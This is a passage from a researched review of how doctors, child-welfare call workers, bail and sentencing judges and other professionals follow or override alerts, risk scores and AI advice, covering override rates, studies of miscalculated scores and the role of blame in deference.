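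Few of the experiments had a human adviser for comparison. Among those in clinical settings, Festor and colleagues' came closest. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, a nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's decision, and only 5% of attempts to change the dose succeeded. But the nurse followed a script and spoke only after the doctor had seen the AI's advice and decided whether to stop it, so this does not show that doctors trust a machine more than a nurse. Qazi and colleagues' design would allow a fairer test if some physicians read the same recommendations, including the planted errors, under a senior colleague's name. The 14-point loss shows that physicians followed bad advice, but without such a group it is unclear whether they did so because it came from ChatGPT.

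## Records and fieldwork from hospitals, courts and welfare offices

Doctors at work override most medication warnings, but physicians in simulated cases often followed wrong advice from an AI. One reason is that a simulated case usually came with a single considered recommendation, while a hospital's prescribing software can interrupt a doctor dozens of times over one patient, often because a simple rule has matched two entries in the record. Work in courts and child-welfare agencies is more like the experiments, because operators see one score or recommendation per case before they decide.

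### Overriding alerts in hospitals

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites older research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49 to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings, most of them unimportant, start ignoring them all.

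An override rate alone cannot show whether this has happened. At one large academic hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. Suppose two doctors each override 42 of the 48, giving both an override rate of 87.5%. One reads every alert and overrides only unimportant ones, while the other dismisses alerts without reading them and can expect to miss three or four of the important ones.

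The hospital replaced its alerts with a more selective set, which cut the number by 75% and improved acceptance. If the 12 alerts that remained out of 48 included all four important ones, the share that mattered would have risen from a twelfth to a third, and reading them would be a better use of a doctor's time.

Many overrides are correct. For example, an allergy alert may concern a drug that the patient has since taken without harm. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alerts that reach people who cannot usefully act on them. One prompts physicians to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists have done their part. Another is meant for hospital admissions but appears when an outpatient doctor opens the record. Dismissing such an alert does no harm in itself, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts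 based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the occasional true warning. False alarms had a similar effect on the students in the simulated steering task.

Clinicians override some alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts.

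| Alerts | Number | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with an earlier painkiller of this type on record | 1,412 | 60% |
| Patient without one | 949 | 4% |
| Slowest metabolisers | 342 | 30% |
| Intermediate metabolisers | 2,019 | 39% |
| Emergency medicine | 75 | 4% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 57% |

The patient's history made by far the largest difference. Clinicians almost always heeded the alert when the painkiller was apparently new to the patient, and mostly overrode it otherwise. Overriding it for these patients could be good judgement, because someone who has already tolerated a drug is probably at less risk than the gene alone suggests, but it could also be a mistake, because some harm from painkillers builds up with use. The differences between specialties may have the same cause, as rheumatologists treat many people who already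 take these drugs.

Clinicians showed no sign of growing fatigue with these alerts. They overrode 40% in both 2020 and 2024, although the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year. Even 612 a year is few for a health system, so most clinicians probably saw the alerts too rarely to tire of them.

Prescribers' compliance also depends on how strictly the software enforces its alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Overall, the system stopped a third of flagged prescriptions. The hospital reserves the strictest level for more serious problems, which explains some of the gap. But doctors who change a prescription because the software requires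 it are following a rule, and may not think any better of the advice.

In Copenhagen, researchers tested a machine-learning system that analysed emergency calls and warned the dispatcher when it detected a probable cardiac arrest. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, recounts that on recorded calls the system had recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and sooner. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. They seem to have largely disregarded the alerts, and nobody has studied why. Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may have lacked training or trust, that the system gave no reasons for its alerts, and that its false alarms risked sending ambulances away from other patients.

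### Child-welfare workers and miscalculated scores

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records. A software fault made some of these scores wrong, creating a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what happened in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

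The fault caused live database queries to sometimes return zero for facts such as a family's earlier contact with the authorities. The county could later recalculate what each score should have been. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. Call workers had heard the call and could still see the original records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

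The researchers compared cases whose displayed scores were similar but whose true scores differed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. If workers had simply followed the display, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

Scores that were too high gave a less clear result. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was at the top of the scale, the system labelled the case for "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Lower down the scale, they investigated cases with exaggerated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. They were therefore better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that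 were too high. Perhaps they feared leaving a child in danger more than visiting a family unnecessarily, although the records cannot confirm this.

These results do not prove that workers recognised the errors. A worker who judged only from the call and the records would also have investigated the underestimated cases more often, because those records were more worrying. However, workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived, which rules out complete neglect of the score. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, but among cases that merited the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Part of that rise may come from the approval rule rather than belief in the score.

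The true score is also only a prediction, so a worker who agrees with it can still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues partially checked for this by looking at what investigators decided after visiting the families. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Most of the workers' extra investigations had therefore gone to families that a second professional also thought needed help. This check does not cover families whom nobody visited.

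The workers resisted bad scores much better than most of the physicians in simulations resisted bad advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was because the workers had independent access to the underlying information and had learned the job before the tool existed. A new employee who has always worked with the score might rely on it more. The researchers also note that departing from a score does not imply distrust. A worker can accept that a family is at high risk and still decline to investigate because a colleague visited recently.

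### How often judges follow risk scores

American judges can usually ignore algorithmic advice without anyone's permission. In Virginia, courts score people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. If the score is below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommend diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this recommendation in 44% of cases.

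Even 44% overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have spared some of these defendants custody anyway. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it, who had similar records, ages and offences. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, so near the cutoff the recommendation changed the choice between custody and diversion in about six cases out of a hundred. Defendants just above the cutoff also received sentences about 23% longer.

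*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city on whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

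Such averages hide large differences between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped predict compliance, but the factors the researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

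Compliance also faded in Virginia and Kentucky. In Virginia, the difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of low-scoring defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail then rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, concludes from more than a million Kentucky cases that judges returned to their previous habits.

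Compliance may fall because judges tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or because the training and publicity wore off, and the records do not show which. In Allegheny County, the higher investigation rate for high-risk cases persisted, possibly because declining those cases required a supervisor's approval. But the county's data cover only the first 17 months, and Kentucky's judges took several years to return to their earlier practices.

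### Whether overrides improved decisions

A judge might override an algorithm because she disagrees about how risky a defendant is, or because she is willing to accept more risk. Only the first reason concerns accuracy. Angelova and colleagues separated the two reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 miss a court date or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, 14 would have done so, or 17.5%. Her overrides replaced some low-scoring defendants with high-scoring ones, which raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. If she had departed from the algorithm's recommendations only by releasing more people, in order of their scores, the two rates would have been equal.

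In reality, nobody can observe the 14, because some of the 80 low-scoring defendants would have been in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offence outside. To estimate the number, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to defendants almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their defendants' conduct indicates how everyone in that group would behave if released. The researchers extrapolated from these lenient judges to a release rate of 100%, and repeated the estimate for different scores.

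On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The method is more reliable for estimating these shares than for identifying which judges belong to each group.

The more and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Override rates therefore cannot be used to identify good judges, and the same is true of attentive doctors. The two groups of judges had similar years of experience, but the less accurate judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*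 (2024), their release rates fell by about 12 percentage points after they had heard a case in which a different defendant, already on pretrial release, was arrested for a serious violent crime.

The judges in this city had little chance to get information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. Allegheny's call workers had detailed records and a caller's account, which may be why their departures from the algorithm look better. The studies also measured different things. The study of judges used later arrests or missed hearings, while the Allegheny study used a recalculated score, so the two do not show that call workers have better judgement than judges.

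Bail law gave the judges one aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct. Sentencing has several aims, which makes it harder to call an override a mistake. Because young people reoffend more, Virginia's tool adds 13 points to the score of anyone under 30, but only nine for having been in custody five or more times before. Judges have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less culpable. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to grant diversion to those under 23 than to older ones. The judges may have believed the prediction but thought that it should not decide the sentence.

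This conflict of aims helps explain why Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending after Virginia adopted the tool. The tool also predicted reoffending poorly. Among people who stayed out of custody, its scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in who was convicted again. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had followed the tool strictly, incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

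The evidence on following advice to release people before trial is mixed. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who usually followed this advice released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending between the defendants assigned to each group. In Kentucky, missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. The effect of following the advice more often presumably depends on which additional defendants judges release.

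#### Overriding human advice

Few of these records include advice from a human that researchers could compare with the system's. The closest case is the mid-Atlantic city, where pretrial officers could recommend a departure from the algorithm and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice were more likely to have such a recommendation in their file. Some judges who appeared to reject the algorithm may therefore have been deferring to the officer, but they may equally have been responding independently to the same facts, such as a threat to a witness.

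Professionals also override guidance written by people, often badly, so poor overrides are not in themselves evidence of prejudice against algorithms. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others on doctors' use of treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification, and many doctors chose no better than at random.

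In Maryland, people sometimes made mistakes when calculating the recommended sentence. A study of these cases, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that for violent offences judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Call workers in Allegheny County showed the opposite tendency, compensating more reliably for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. In both settings, whether operators correct an error seems to depend on its direction as well as its size.

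### Professional standing and control over the work

A court file records that a judge departed from a recommendation, but not what she thought of it. Researchers can learn this through interviews and observation. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings reported using risk scores selectively, rather than adopting or rejecting them wholesale, and for reasons that went beyond the accuracy of the prediction. If so, an average compliance rate mixes cases in which a judge gave the score weight with cases in which it merely matched what she wanted to do.

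Judges can be selective because they make the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the risk score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge, explaining why he ignored the tool, said, "I also don't go to psychics."

Radiologists have similar independence. None of the tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied explained its conclusions. The chest radiologists could still check what their tool had marked on a scan, but the bone-age tool gave only a number. Being able to check may be why the chest radiologists, unlike Dr. D's department, regularly revised their readings. Professionals who value their judgement may find it easier to take advice that they can check and then adopt as their own judgement.

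Workers with less formal authority have other ways to resist. Some police officers have ignored the "hot spots" that predictive software told them to patrol, and some have tampered with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers could not listen to their conversations. When a tool also lets managers watch its users, low compliance may be a protest against supervision rather than a sign that users distrust the predictions.

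Seniority has no consistent effect. Experience did not predict whether overrides were good or bad in the mid-Atlantic city, but age helped predict compliance in the study by Anwar and colleagues. Expertise can also reduce compliance. Angelova and colleagues cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

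These records don't show whether people defer more to a tool they chose themselves, because a legislature, a county or a hospital's management introduced the tools and the operators had to work with them. Some of the resistance to a score may therefore be resentment at how the tool was introduced. An employer could test this by letting some teams choose between equally accurate tools and assigning the same tools to other teams.

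### How blame produces deference without trust

An operator may follow advice she does not believe if she expects to suffer more for wrongly rejecting it than for wrongly accepting it. Suppose she disagrees with a system and puts the probability that it is right at p. Write F for the blame she expects if she follows the advice and it proves wrong, and R for the blame if she rejects it and it proves right. Following the advice then carries less expected blame when:

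p > F / (F + R)

If an operator would be blamed equally for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice, she should follow the advice only when she thinks it more likely right than wrong. If rejecting good advice would bring three times as much blame, she should follow any advice that she thinks has more than a 25% chance of being right. She would then adopt a recommendation that she thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong. Her distrust would show up in a questionnaire, but the hospital's or court's records would show only that she complied.

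Even without an algorithm, bail judges face more blame for a bad release than for a needless detention. If they release someone who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody will ever learn that a person in jail would have behaved well. A judge who expects nine times as much blame for a bad release will release only defendants whose risk she puts below 10%. If an official recommendation to release reduces the ratio to four, she will accept risks of up to 20%, even though her estimate of each defendant's risk has not changed.

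The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky to compare cases in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the algorithm's predictions had stayed the same. Judges had therefore learned nothing new about the defendant's risk. Albright argues that this advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Judges could also have learned from the recommendations where officials drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and some may have wanted to respect that line for its own sake.

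An earlier version of the same research, Albright (2023), reports that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

Virginia's sentencing guidelines used a separate risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those with high scores. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that after the score was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told them that a low score made leniency easier to defend. They consider this explanation, which they call a political shield, the most plausible because the score ranked offenders against each other but did not show how likely any of them was to reoffend.

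The same fear of blame can make judges follow advice to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Releasing someone against official advice had probably become too dangerous politically, since the judges are unlikely to have trusted the algorithm more for just a few weeks. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference brought little benefit to the public.

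De-Arteaga and colleagues cite some laboratory studies in which people who expected to answer to others showed less automation bias. The effect probably depends on what they must answer for. People who have to explain how they reached a decision have a reason to check the advice, while people who will be criticised only if the outcome is bad have a reason to follow it. An organisation that records every override but never asks operators why they agreed also creates pressure to follow the advice.

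The same reasoning applies to doctors, whose F and R depend on how patients, colleagues and courts would view an error. If a radiologist dismisses a correct AI finding, a lawyer could later use the written record of her disagreement against her. If she accepts a false one, she usually orders another test, and few people would blame her for that. She might therefore act on findings she thinks are probably false. The incentive could reverse when following the AI would mean departing from accepted treatment, because the customary choice is then easier to defend.

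### When clients also consult AI

Professionals also react to AI advice that their clients seek. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with about 180 to 300 participants. Participants read that they had advised a client, for example on investments, and that the client had then sought a second opinion from either an AI or another human adviser. They were less motivated to keep working with a client who had consulted an AI, and rated that client as less competent and less warm. They reacted this way even when the client had used the AI only for background information.

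The comparison was with another human adviser, so a general dislike of second opinions cannot explain the result. Spassova and Palmeira attribute it to professional identity. Advisers consider AI much less capable than a trained person, so they feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. Only the first of the four experiments used people with real advisory experience, and all four used imagined clients.

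An insulted professional might also give the AI's answer less weight than it deserves. A doctor whose patient arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis has to judge the diagnosis while responding to the patient's apparent lack of confidence. The experiments measured advisers' motivation and their opinions of the client, so they do not show whether an insulted adviser would reject a correct suggestion. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same second opinions, some right and some wrong, and varying whether the patient got them from a chatbot or another doctor.
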